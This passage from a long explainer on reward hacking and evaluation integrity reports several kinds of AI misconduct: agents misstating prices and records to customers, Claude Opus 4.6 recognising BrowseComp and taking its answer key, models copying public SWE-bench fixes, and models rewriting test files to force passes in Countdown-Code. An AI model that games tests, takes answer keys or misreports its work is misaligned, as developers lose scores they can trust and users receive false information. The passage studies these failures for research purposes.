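- whether it described the policy accurately
- whether it did what it claimed to have done
- whether it correctly reported the data it had looked up

The gating rule combines these into a stricter measure of success. It multiplies the benchmark's score by six others, all of them either 0 or 1, so a single 0 means the agent fails. The six cover the four parts of integrity, respect for the customer's wishes, and answering the customer's questions. An agent that books the right flight but gives the customer the wrong departure time therefore fails. The rule leaves out efficiency, so an agent can be slow and still pass.

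The table shows the effects of gating. The last two columns give the share of tasks that an agent completed in all four runs, a measure of reliability.

| Model and domain | Success rate | After gating | Successes that were corrupt | Success in all four runs | After gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
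| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes the benchmark counted were corrupt, meaning that they contained at least one violation. No model did more than 24 percent of the tasks properly in all four runs. Mistral beat Kimi on the retail tasks by the benchmark's count, 68 percent to 61, but lost, 16 percent to 27, when successes with violations were excluded. If a developer had trained Mistral on the retail score, about three out of four of the successes rewarded at the start of training would have contained at least one violation.

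Some of these errors were serious. Mistral told one customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got his agreement, and charged $209 to his gift card. Kimi told another that his flight left at 5 p.m. when the record showed 11 p.m. A third customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked her up and found that she had a regular membership, but still described her as a Gold member in its note to the human colleague taking over the case. All three conversations earned full marks because the final database was as expected.

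Other violations were much milder, but the gate treats them all alike, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The audit faulted Kimi for not mentioning the cabin-upgrade exception when it told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified, yet by another standard Opus did wrong by using that exception. Gating can't resolve this conflict, because whoever applies it still has to decide what the policy means. Cao and colleagues also say that their method doesn't cover unwritten norms.

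### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5 was both the judge in this audit and one of the three models audited. It read each conversation along with the policy and the expected result, and reported any violations. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline conversations that it had marked as corrupt successes. They confirmed 30 of the 32 from GPT-5, 34 of the 36 from Kimi and 60 of the 63 from Mistral, or about 95 percent overall. GPT-5's mistakes as judge included treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different in meaning, and blaming the agent when the simulation had stopped early.

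This is good evidence that most of the reported violations were real. It can't show how many the judge missed, because the researchers selected the 131 conversations from those the judge had flagged. That matters most for GPT-5's own results, since GPT-5 was also the judge. If it tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, its 27 percent figure is too low and its lead over the other models is too large. Checking this would require reading a sample of the GPT-5 conversations that GPT-5 judged clean, or repeating the judging with a different model. The problem affects the comparison between Mistral and Kimi less, since neither was judging itself.

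### Faults in the answer key

The hand check also uncovered faults in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a $128 basic economy ticket. She has no insurance and doesn't qualify for a cancellation, and the expected outcome is that the agent refuses and changes nothing. GPT-5 refused to cancel the ticket, change its date or add insurance to it. It then searched for other flights and offered her a new booking for $186, which she accepted.

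The simulated customer's acceptance also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 couldn't make the booking. The database stayed unchanged, and the attempt scored 1. If GPT-5 had completed the booking, it would have scored 0, although the policy lets agents book flights and GPT-5 had followed the booking procedure. The task's written conditions prohibited only cancelling or changing the old reservation, but the database check counted any new record as a failure. GPT-5 did make a mistake by trying to transfer the customer to a human after she had said she didn't want that, but the proposed booking was a reasonable way to help her.

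Mistral also scored 1 on this task. It told the customer it could cancel her ticket and give her a $100 certificate, neither of which the policy permitted. It also offered her a flight whose number and price it had made up. She asked it to cancel the ticket, but the conversation ended before Mistral did so.

This is not an isolated fault. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 with known problems in their grading or specification. The university's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned set of 26 tasks describes the problems in the other 24. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, and some tasks asked for actions on dates that had already passed. Others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy did not allow it to cancel, so an agent could earn the reward only by breaking the rules. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the next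 version of the test, includes corrections from an audit by Amazon and several from Anthropic.

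## Correct answers taken from an answer key

Unlike the airline agents, an agent with web access can sometimes see the answer key used to score it, because the answers to many public benchmarks are stored online. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the stored answers.

### Two questions out of 1,266

The benchmark was BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of web research, which has 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on it both as a single agent and as a team in which one agent coordinated the work and others searched.

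The answer-key cases were two of the team runs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. In one case, after the agents had processed about 30 million tokens in twelve languages and hundreds of searches had failed, the model began to reason about the question itself. The question was so specific that the model suspected it had been written for an exam or a benchmark. The model also considered that the question might have no answer and be a test of whether an AI would admit that. It went through the benchmarks it knew of, identified BrowseComp and obtained the answers. In one of the two runs it confirmed the answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it, while in the other it submitted the answer directly.

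The model tried the same thing on 16 other questions and failed for technical reasons. In four cases it abandoned the original research to search for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer.

The Decoder puts the rate of such cases at 0.24 percent for single agents and 0.87 percent for teams. Those rates correspond to 3 and 11 questions, the same numbers of "unintended solutions" that Anthropic lists in its revised report on Opus 4.6. Only two runs obtained the answer key, so the rates seem to include other leaks, such as answers posted on a public page. With counts this small, the gap between single agents and teams could be partly due to chance.

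Anthropic did not treat the behaviour as a security problem, because nobody had restricted how the model could search. But it did see reason to worry about what a model might do to finish a task, particularly a long and expensive one. The lack of a restriction is a good reason not to call the model disobedient, but it doesn't affect whether the answers should count. BrowseComp measures how well an agent can find things on the web, and a model that has the answer key doesn't need to find them.

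Anthropic corrected the scores in two ways. It marked the three single-agent answers wrong, which lowered the single-agent score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. For the team's 11 answers, it blocked the leaks and ran the questions again. The team got 8 of the 11 right, so its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9 percent. When Anthropic did the same rerun for another model, Sonnet 4.6, the model got only 5 of 11 right.

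Rerunning a question shows whether the model can answer it without the leak, which is closer to what the benchmark is meant to measure. It also slightly favors the model, because the team got no second try at questions it had answered wrong without using the leak.

A more drastic remedy is to replace the questions. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) treats BrowseComp as compromised and generates new questions from live web pages. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, answered 46.2 percent of them correctly. The new questions may be harder, so we can't tell from this low score how much leaks had inflated scores on BrowseComp.

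### Bug fixes that already exist

Looking up answers appears to be far more common on coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual give an agent a real software project with a bug, then run tests on the agent's fix. The projects' programmers fixed these bugs long ago, and their fixes are public.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit by Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, including its own model, Composer 2.5. A second AI agent read 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting and judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix in each run. The agent saw the problem and everything the model did, but not whether the repair passed, so the result couldn't influence its verdict.

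One study found that in 63 percent of the successful repairs, the model had looked up the fix rather than working it out. In 57 percent of all runs, it found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it took the fix from the project's stored history, which was still among the files it was given.

Cursor then ran the benchmarks again with the history removed and the internet closed, except for downloads of standard software packages.

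| Model and benchmark | Access open | Access closed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8, Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5, Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, Multilingual | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6, Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

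Open access changed how the models compared. On the Multilingual tasks, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with access open but by only 6.0 with it closed, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 with access open but lower with it closed.

The 63 percent figure can make Opus 4.8 seem more dependent on looking up repairs than it was. Its score on SWE-bench Pro would have fallen to about 32 percent if it had been unable to make any of the repairs it looked up. The score fell only to 73 percent, which suggests that the model could have made roughly three quarters of those repairs by itself. The BrowseComp team likewise got 8 of its 11 questions right without the leaks. Models often look up answers they could have worked out, perhaps because looking them up is quicker or more certain to pass.

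Part of the drop may have other causes. Blocking internet access cuts an agent off from documentation as well as from fixes. Some of the benchmark's tasks are also faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. If some of these have tests that reject correct repairs, an agent working alone could fix the bug properly and still fail. A copied fix would pass because the tests were built around it.

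Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, since Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and names Cursor's own as an example. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop in the study, and Jain says the company doesn't consider its open-access score reliable. The post doesn't include an error rate for the auditing agent. According to the post, models looked for fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping, and SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from the task files.

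A separate audit by the data company Datacurve, reported in ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), found that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had taken the fix from the stored history in more than 12 percent of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed. Datacurve labelled these runs "CHEATED". Yet Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on that benchmark when Cursor closed access. The two audits may have used different prompts and settings, or Opus 4.6 may have been copying fixes that it could have written itself.

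### The same fix for a user, a test and a training run

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a bug in a public library, and the agent finds that the library's maintainers fixed it last year. The programmer would be glad to hear this, because the maintainers have reviewed their fix, other people have been using it, and installing the newer version may be enough. An agent that ignored the fix and spent an hour writing its own would do a worse job.

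In one run from Cursor's audit, the task was to fix a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the copy of jq on its machine already included the fix. It concluded that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution. That search would have been useful to a user, but on the benchmark it meant that the score no longer measured the ability to repair bugs.

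Snorkel AI (2026), which builds coding benchmarks, published extracts from models' reasoning on its own test. Claude Fable 5 noticed that a task seemed to match a change in the original project and wanted to see that change "for reference", as a working engineer might. Opus 4.8 wrote that it was doing a benchmark task with a deliberately introduced bug, and decided to compare the code with an earlier version to find what had changed. Opus's reasoning is more troubling, because it recognised the test and used that knowledge to avoid the work. But finding the existing fix would distort the score equally in both cases. Philosophers' work on intended results helps to answer the harder question of what we can infer about a model's intentions from its words.

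Jain accepts that some tests should leave access open, because they are meant to measure how well an agent uses everything around a real codebase. The designer has to decide what the score should measure and then set up the environment to match.

A training task is more like a test than a user's request, because the developer already has the fix and wants the model to get better at writing fixes. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin report that one of the AI company Poolside's models, during reinforcement learning, jumped 20 percent on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64 percent. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team was suspicious because the model had not improved similarly on other benchmarks, and they found that the task files still contained the projects' history, which put the fixes within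 the model's reach.

Suppose that in five attempts at a bug, the model copies the stored fix twice, writes a correct repair itself once and fails twice. If every passing repair earns a reward of 1, the mean reward is 0.6 and each success gets an advantage of +0.4, so copying receives twice as much total reinforcement as repairing. If copying always works, the model may end up copying every time. Every attempt then earns 1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing more about repairing bugs, so it will be unprepared for a new bug that nobody has fixed.

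If the developer scores the copies as 0, the mean falls to 0.2. The model's own repair gets +0.8, while the copies get −0.2 each, the same as the failures. This encourages real repairs, but it also discourages the model from checking whether a fix exists, which users may want it to do. The developer could instead discard the copied attempts before calculating the mean. The model's own repair would then get about +0.67 and each failure about −0.33, and training would not directly encourage or discourage copying. Removing the fix before the attempts is better still, because the model then practices repairing bugs in all five, although it could still recall a fix it saw in pretraining.

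### Where to draw the line

For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, Anthropic used the source of a correct answer to decide whether it counted. When it tested Opus 4.5 with web search, it flagged a correct response if the model had visited a site known to host answer sheets, if the record contained the words "last exam", or if another Claude model judged that the answer had come from an online source. People then reviewed every flagged record and changed the confirmed cases to incorrect. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also blocked a list of sites in advance. A better detector later found three cases that the first check had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1 to 53.0 percent.

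This rule ignores motive, so a model that comes across the answer by accident during an ordinary search loses the mark, just like one that went looking for the key. That is reasonable for a test score, because neither answer is evidence of ability. But if the rule were used as a training reward, it would penalise the first model for an accident.

Finding a benchmark question online may be harmless if the answer isn't there too. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes search results that merely point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain the question with its answer. When Alibaba's Tongyi research agent was tested on MedMCQA, a medical exam, it was right 97.5 percent of the time when it had found the answer, 84.4 percent when its searches had only pointed to benchmark sites, and 61.7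 percent when it had found the question without the answer. Agents may search longer on questions they find hard, so the low figure doesn't mean that seeing the question hurt accuracy. But it doesn't support penalizing an agent that found only the question.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents may use published methods and search a saved copy of the web from 1 October 2026, but can't download code, data or models. An attempt counts as an exploit only if the agent's commands show that it was trying to raise its score without doing the intended engineering work. The agent's written reasoning can support this finding but is never required, because models differ greatly in how much they reveal.

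AI reviewers read all 2,912 runs, and people checked each exploit that was counted. Exploit attempts appeared in 38 runs, or 1.3 percent, including attempts that failed or that the agent later undid. Cole and colleagues set eight scores to zero, which changed no model's rank, and listed eleven borderline cases separately.

This line is hard to apply to ten of the 38. The task was to write a program that turns unfamiliar engineering drawings into three-dimensional models, but the agents wrote programs that returned stored copies of the public examples. Reusing public work is allowed, and Cole and colleagues call these the least clear-cut of the exploits they counted. They included them because a program that returns stored examples doesn't convert drawings. The benchmark's designers had anticipated this shortcut and set the task's zero point at the score such a copy would get, so copying earned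 little even before the audit.

The two rules suit different purposes. Under the Humanity's Last Exam rule, the 16 failed attempts to get BrowseComp's answers would cost the model only the marks it lost by failing. An audit like OWE-Bench's would record the attempts, which is useful to a developer who wants to know what the model is inclined to do. But the OWE-Bench rule would not count an answer found by accident as an exploit, so a benchmark with answers on the open web would also need to regrade answers found that way.

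OWE-Bench has less need for regrading because its designers accepted a task only if adapting public work still left substantial engineering to do. When Cole and colleagues ran five models with and without web search, the average reward differed by only 0.003 on a scale where 1 is the estimated ceiling. Of 180 ideas that agents found online and used in their final work, 132 also appeared in the same model's runs without search. A developer who trained on tasks like these could allow web access and reward the result, because a model that found the published method would still have substantial engineering to do.

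## Correct mathematics answers from unsound reasoning

Even without access to the answer key, a model may get a correct answer by remembering it from its training text or by making two mistakes that cancel out. Mathematics is a good subject for studying this because a program can check the short final answer while ignoring the long argument for it. An unsound correct answer, known in papers as a false positive, is one whose written reasoning does not establish it. An outcome reward gives such an answer full credit.

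Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked for correct answers reached by unsound reasoning from Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained with an outcome reward. They collected four responses to each of 170 problems, most of them from competitions. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then sorted the correct answers that had unsound reasoning into six types.

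| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The model tests a few cases and asserts a general rule, which happens to be true | n² + n is even for 1, 2 and 3, so it is always even | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | The answer doesn't depend on the error | The model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | The model doesn't check that a step is allowed | It divides by x without ruling out zero, and x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
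| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes something unproved that holds in this case | It assumes the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method produces the right number | It cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle steps | The reasoning breaks down, then the right expression appears without a derivation | After several confused steps, it writes x = 1003 | 21 |

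Some of these types are more serious than others. A student who divides by x without checking for zero has usually found the right method and left out a step. Cancelling matching digits, as with the sixes, gives the wrong answer for nearly every other fraction.

One problem from the study concerns a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications, the point is at (−7, −1). Where did it start? Undoing one application takes three moves: reflect in the y-axis, move down 2, and reflect in the x-axis. But the model counted each move as undoing a whole application, so it stopped after six moves:

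(−7, −1) → (7, −1) → (7, −3) → (7, 3) → (−7, 3) → (−7, 1) → (−7, −1)

The model had undone two applications of the process instead of six. Its answer was still correct because the process turns (x, y) into (−x, 2 − y), and doing that twice returns every point to its start. The model's reasoning did not use this fact. If the question had specified four applications, the model's method would have given (−7, 3), while the correct answer would still have been (−7, −1).

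A second model, which Mang and colleagues had trained with a reward for its reasoning, did use the fact that two applications cancel out, and solved the problem with a valid argument. Its solution also counted as unsound, because it made an error in an unnecessary final check. A raw count of unsound answers therefore includes both invalid methods and good arguments that contain a harmless error.

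### Answers available without reasoning

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer without reasoning. They collected its 64 top-ranked candidates using beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers as the model writes. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83 percent of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of problems with other types of unsound answer.

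Blind guessing would do far worse. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the competitions used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4 percent of the time. The model's candidates were not spread evenly over that range, which suggests that it had some idea of what the answer should look like. For a problem whose answer was 540, they included 480, 600, 768 and 1,200, the last of which is too large to be an AIME answer.

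Mang and colleagues think that memory of published answers is a likely contributor, but they describe the link as a correlation. The 63 percent figure for other unsound answers is also high. The comparison leaves out problems that the model solved soundly, where it might have been able to produce the answer without deriving it just as often. The annotators found only 21 miracle steps, so the 83 percent figure probably rests on a small sample. Still, the probe shows that the model can often produce the answer without deriving it.

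### How often leading models do this

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of the time on 32 questions. They chose questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each leading model had one attempt at each question, and human annotators read the results.

| Model | Correct answers | Unsound | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
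| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The questions tend to elicit unsound answers, so these rates are probably higher than the models' usual ones. The rate for o4-mini may also be inflated, because the model wrote so little that the annotators sometimes couldn't tell how it had reached its answer.

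Newer models still take shortcuts. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* that 8.2 to 44.1 percent of the answers credited to frontier models came from what they call solution hacking. The rate rose with difficulty, from 2.2 percent on common problems to 28.3 percent on olympiad problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam.

However, their definition covers any correct solution that bypasses the reasoning a problem was meant to test, and some of those solutions are sound. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, found the primes nearby, and multiplied runs of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves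 the answer is right. The method is therefore sound, which makes it closer to AlphaGo's Move 37 than to the ten-dollar rule in the shirt problem.

Ren and colleagues' automatic detector is also imprecise. On 300 solutions labelled by experts, it agreed with the experts about three quarters of the time and caught 61 percent of the hacks they identified. It flagged 32.4 percent of the solutions, compared with the experts' 35.2 percent, so about a third of its flags were on solutions the experts considered clean. The misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out on this sample, although the researchers call their rates lower bounds.

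### Why outcome rewards can favour sound reasoning anyway

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an outcome reward improves reasoning on average, even though it depends only on the answer. The paper's theorem assumes that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

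Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning. Sound reasoning gives the right answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning with probability β. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

DeepSeek's version of the advantage also divides by the standard deviation σ. In a large group of responses, the average advantage of the sound ones is

(α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

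and the average advantage of the unsound ones is

(β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ.

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound reasoning more likely on average and unsound reasoning less likely.

Suppose that 30 of 100 responses are sound, and that the fraction with right answers is α = 0.8 for sound responses and β = 0.2 for unsound ones. Then 24 of the 30 sound responses and 14 of the 70 unsound ones are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward μ is 0.38 and the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)), or about 0.485. Every right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.38)/0.485, or +1.28, and every wrong one gets −0.78. The average advantage is +0.87 for the sound responses and −0.37 for the unsound ones.

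A correct answer from unsound reasoning still gets +1.28, the same as one from sound reasoning. The average for unsound responses is negative only because the other 56 gave wrong answers. The theorem therefore describes what happens over many responses, and it doesn't mean that training discourages any particular unsound argument that reached the correct answer. In this example, 14 of the 38 rewarded responses, or 37 percent, are unsound.

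Chance matters more in small groups. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantages for groups of five, calculated with a slightly different standard deviation. A correct answer gets +1.79 if it is the only one in its group, but +0.45 if four of the five are correct. The advantage is therefore largest for a lone correct answer on a hard problem, which is also the correct answer most likely to be lucky. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *FAPO* that a model's correct answers more often came from unsound reasoning on problems it seldom got right.

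### When the shortcut works better than the reasoning

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, because a model may have learned biases in earlier training that happen to give right answers. Suppose the unsound responses in the example are instead recalled answers, which are right 95 percent of the time. With 30 percent sound responses and α still 0.8, the mean reward rises to 0.905 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.293. Sound reasoning then gets an average advantage of −0.36, and recall gets +0.15. Training therefore discourages sound reasoning, because it gives wrong answers more often than recall does.

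The same algebra applies to any method of answering. If a method succeeds with probability s, its average advantage is (s − μ)/σ, so training reinforces any shortcut whose success rate exceeds the group's mean, μ, even if sound reasoning succeeds more often.

This can happen even when the theorem's assumption holds, because "unsound" covers both effective shortcuts and confused attempts that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose the 70 unsound responses in the first example consist of 10 recalled answers and 60 confused attempts.

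| Method | Responses | Success rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 30 | 80% | +0.87 |
| Recalled answer | 10 | 95% | +1.17 |
| Muddled attempt | 60 | 7.5% | −0.63 |

Unsound responses as a whole still succeed 20 percent of the time, so the theorem applies and the share of sound reasoning rises. But training favors recall even more strongly. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as chance successes become rarer. In this example β rises, because training removes the muddled attempts and keeps the recalled answers. Once the muddled attempts are gone, the mean success rate is between 80 and 95 percent, and sound reasoning has a below-average success rate.

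As in the shirt example, varied problems lower a shortcut's success rate, and unpublished ones defeat recall.

Experiments with deliberately flawed training show that a reliable shortcut can spread widely. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, so a model could either solve the puzzle or edit the files to make the test pass. The researchers first trained the models on about 15,600 examples from o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2 percent of them. The models hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating more than 96 percent of the time, and its real success rate collapsed. Rewriting the test nearly always produces a pass, so it earns more than the mean reward of any group of attempts that includes honest failures.

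The outcome also depended on the model. Of eight models trained without the cheating examples, six never learned to cheat, and Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat even when trained with them. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) reports a similar loss of reasoning ability in models that learned to exploit leaked hints or a faulty answer checker.

Khalifa and colleagues consider ordinary mathematics training nearly free of such loopholes, because matching the answer is almost the same as solving the problem. That is fair if the developer wants only right answers, but if the developer also wants sound reasoning, a correct answer reached without it is a loophole too.

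Ordinary mathematics training gives less dramatic results than these experiments. Ding and colleagues found that 20 to 40 percent of the correct answers from three models rested on unsound reasoning. They then trained one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an outcome reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that rested on unsound reasoning stayed at about 30 percent, so correct answers with sound and unsound reasoning both became more common as wrong answers became rarer. We would expect something like this from the three-method example, at least early in training.

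In a further trial, Ding and colleagues had another model identify correct answers with unsound reasoning, and rewarded those answers the same as wrong ones. The trained model improved more slowly at first but did better on AIME problems in the end. Rewarding such answers may therefore help a model while it can hardly solve any problems, but hinder it once it can solve more.

### Counting only reasoning that a judge approves

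Wen and colleagues developed their theorem in response to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is right. Yue and colleagues had found that trained models outperformed their original versions on a single attempt, but the original versions caught up when K was large. They concluded that training only makes a model more likely to use solutions it already had.

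A large K also makes a correct answer by luck more likely. Someone who made 1,024 random guesses from 0 to 999 would have about a 64 percent chance of hitting the answer to an AIME problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this objection and proposes counting only the problems that a model answers correctly in at least a set proportion of its attempts. This exposes guessing, but it would still count problems whose answers the model reliably recalls.

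The measure Wen and colleagues propose, CoT-Pass@K, counts an answer only if it is right and a judge approves the chain of thought. If D of a model's G responses to a problem meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of K responses contains none of the D good ones.

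They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by outcome reward. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the original model caught up on ordinary Pass@K but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K, even at K = 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and training did not improve results on a fifth, which includes many physics problems.

Some of the untrained model's correct answers clearly should not have counted as successes. On a tetrahedron problem, it used a wrong formula for the volume and put wrong numbers into a determinant. It then wrote "After calculating the values", with no calculation, and gave the correct answer, 104.

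Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and examined the model as it trained. The share of its correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the start, unlike in Ding and colleagues' run. But by step 180, when the model got most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

The judge was a fairly small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It checked each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues reported results for solutions that passed at least one, at least two, or all three checks. Repeating a check helps with random errors, but not with errors the judge makes every time. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

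### Tests of the judge and of the claim

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested the judge by deliberately damaging solutions. The test used several altered copies of each of 720 correct solutions. The table shows how often three judges, including the original one, approved the reasoning.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
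|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference, and deleting the last quarter led to a drop of only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges mostly penalized wrong final answers, and penalized them less when the same wrong number appeared throughout. The original judge approved most solutions with wrong answers. This is a poor sign for a judge of reasoning, though it doesn't directly inflate CoT-Pass@K, which checks the answer separately.

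One altered number in a long solution is a mild fault that a lenient reader might treat as a slip. The judges do react to something in worse solutions. Qwen3.6 approved 62 percent of the correct answers from an older generation of models, including the Qwen2.5 family that Wen and colleagues used, and 95 percent of those from a newer one. With 64 attempts per problem, the gap between Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K averaged 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer. The newer models may reason better, or they may write in a style that judges approve more often. The audit's results fit either explanation, and the same doubt applies to Wen and colleagues' comparison of a trained model with an untrained one.

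*Steepest Paths First* (2026) used the same kind of measure on 50 hard problems, but with a larger judge, and counted a solution only if the judge approved it all three times. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 5 problems without a thinking stage and 25 with one. The trained versions solved between 23 and 30. Letting the model think first therefore closed most of the gap without reinforcement learning. This suggests that outcome rewards do lead to more sound solutions, but largely by making the model reason in a way it already could when asked.

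In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) also found fewer errors in individual steps after training, but cautioned that this doesn't make the whole argument valid. Their evidence is weak because their judge classified only 57.8 percent of a hand-labelled set correctly.

Another test of the claim is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at each token, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its final answer differed from its confidence after the full reasoning. They also measured whether a second model could work out an answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

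They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic exercises. The influence of the reasoning on the answer decreased on 19 of them, and the second measure decreased on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

Written reasoning that doesn't affect the answer isn't necessarily unsound, and the model may be doing a valid calculation inside its network. But a judge that reads the text would be grading something the answer doesn't depend on, so rewarding better reasoning could improve the text without changing how the model gets its answers.

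## Reward models that grade the reasoning as well as the answer

In the shirt problem, an outcome reward scored the false ten-dollar rule as highly as the sound method. A reward model that evaluates the whole response can score the two differently, depending on what its developers trained it to reward.

### Three ways to score a lucky answer

The lucky answer has two steps: "twenty percent off means ten dollars off" and "40 + 10 = 50".

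An *outcome reward model* learns from responses labelled right or wrong and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. If it recognises $50 as correct, it gives the lucky answer a score close to 1.

A *process reward model* scores each step, and the training program then combines the step scores into one number. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tests two models whose scores are combined differently. One, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success after each step, so the response gets the score of its last step. The other, from Qwen, looks for the first mistake, so the response gets its lowest step score. The lucky answer has reached $50 by its second step, and a model that predicts success should score that step highly. A model that looks for mistakes may give the first step a low score, in which case later steps can't raise the response's score,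 or it may let the first step pass because the discount on this shirt really was ten dollars.

A *rubric reward model* gets a list of criteria for each problem. For the shirt, a rubric might give 5 points for recognising that $40 is 80 percent of the original price, 3 for working out the original price from that, and 2 for stating $50. The lucky answer gets 2 points out of 10.

The table applies plausible scores of each kind to the same five responses as before.

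| Reward model | Sound answer | Lucky answer | Each wrong answer | Advantage of the lucky answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
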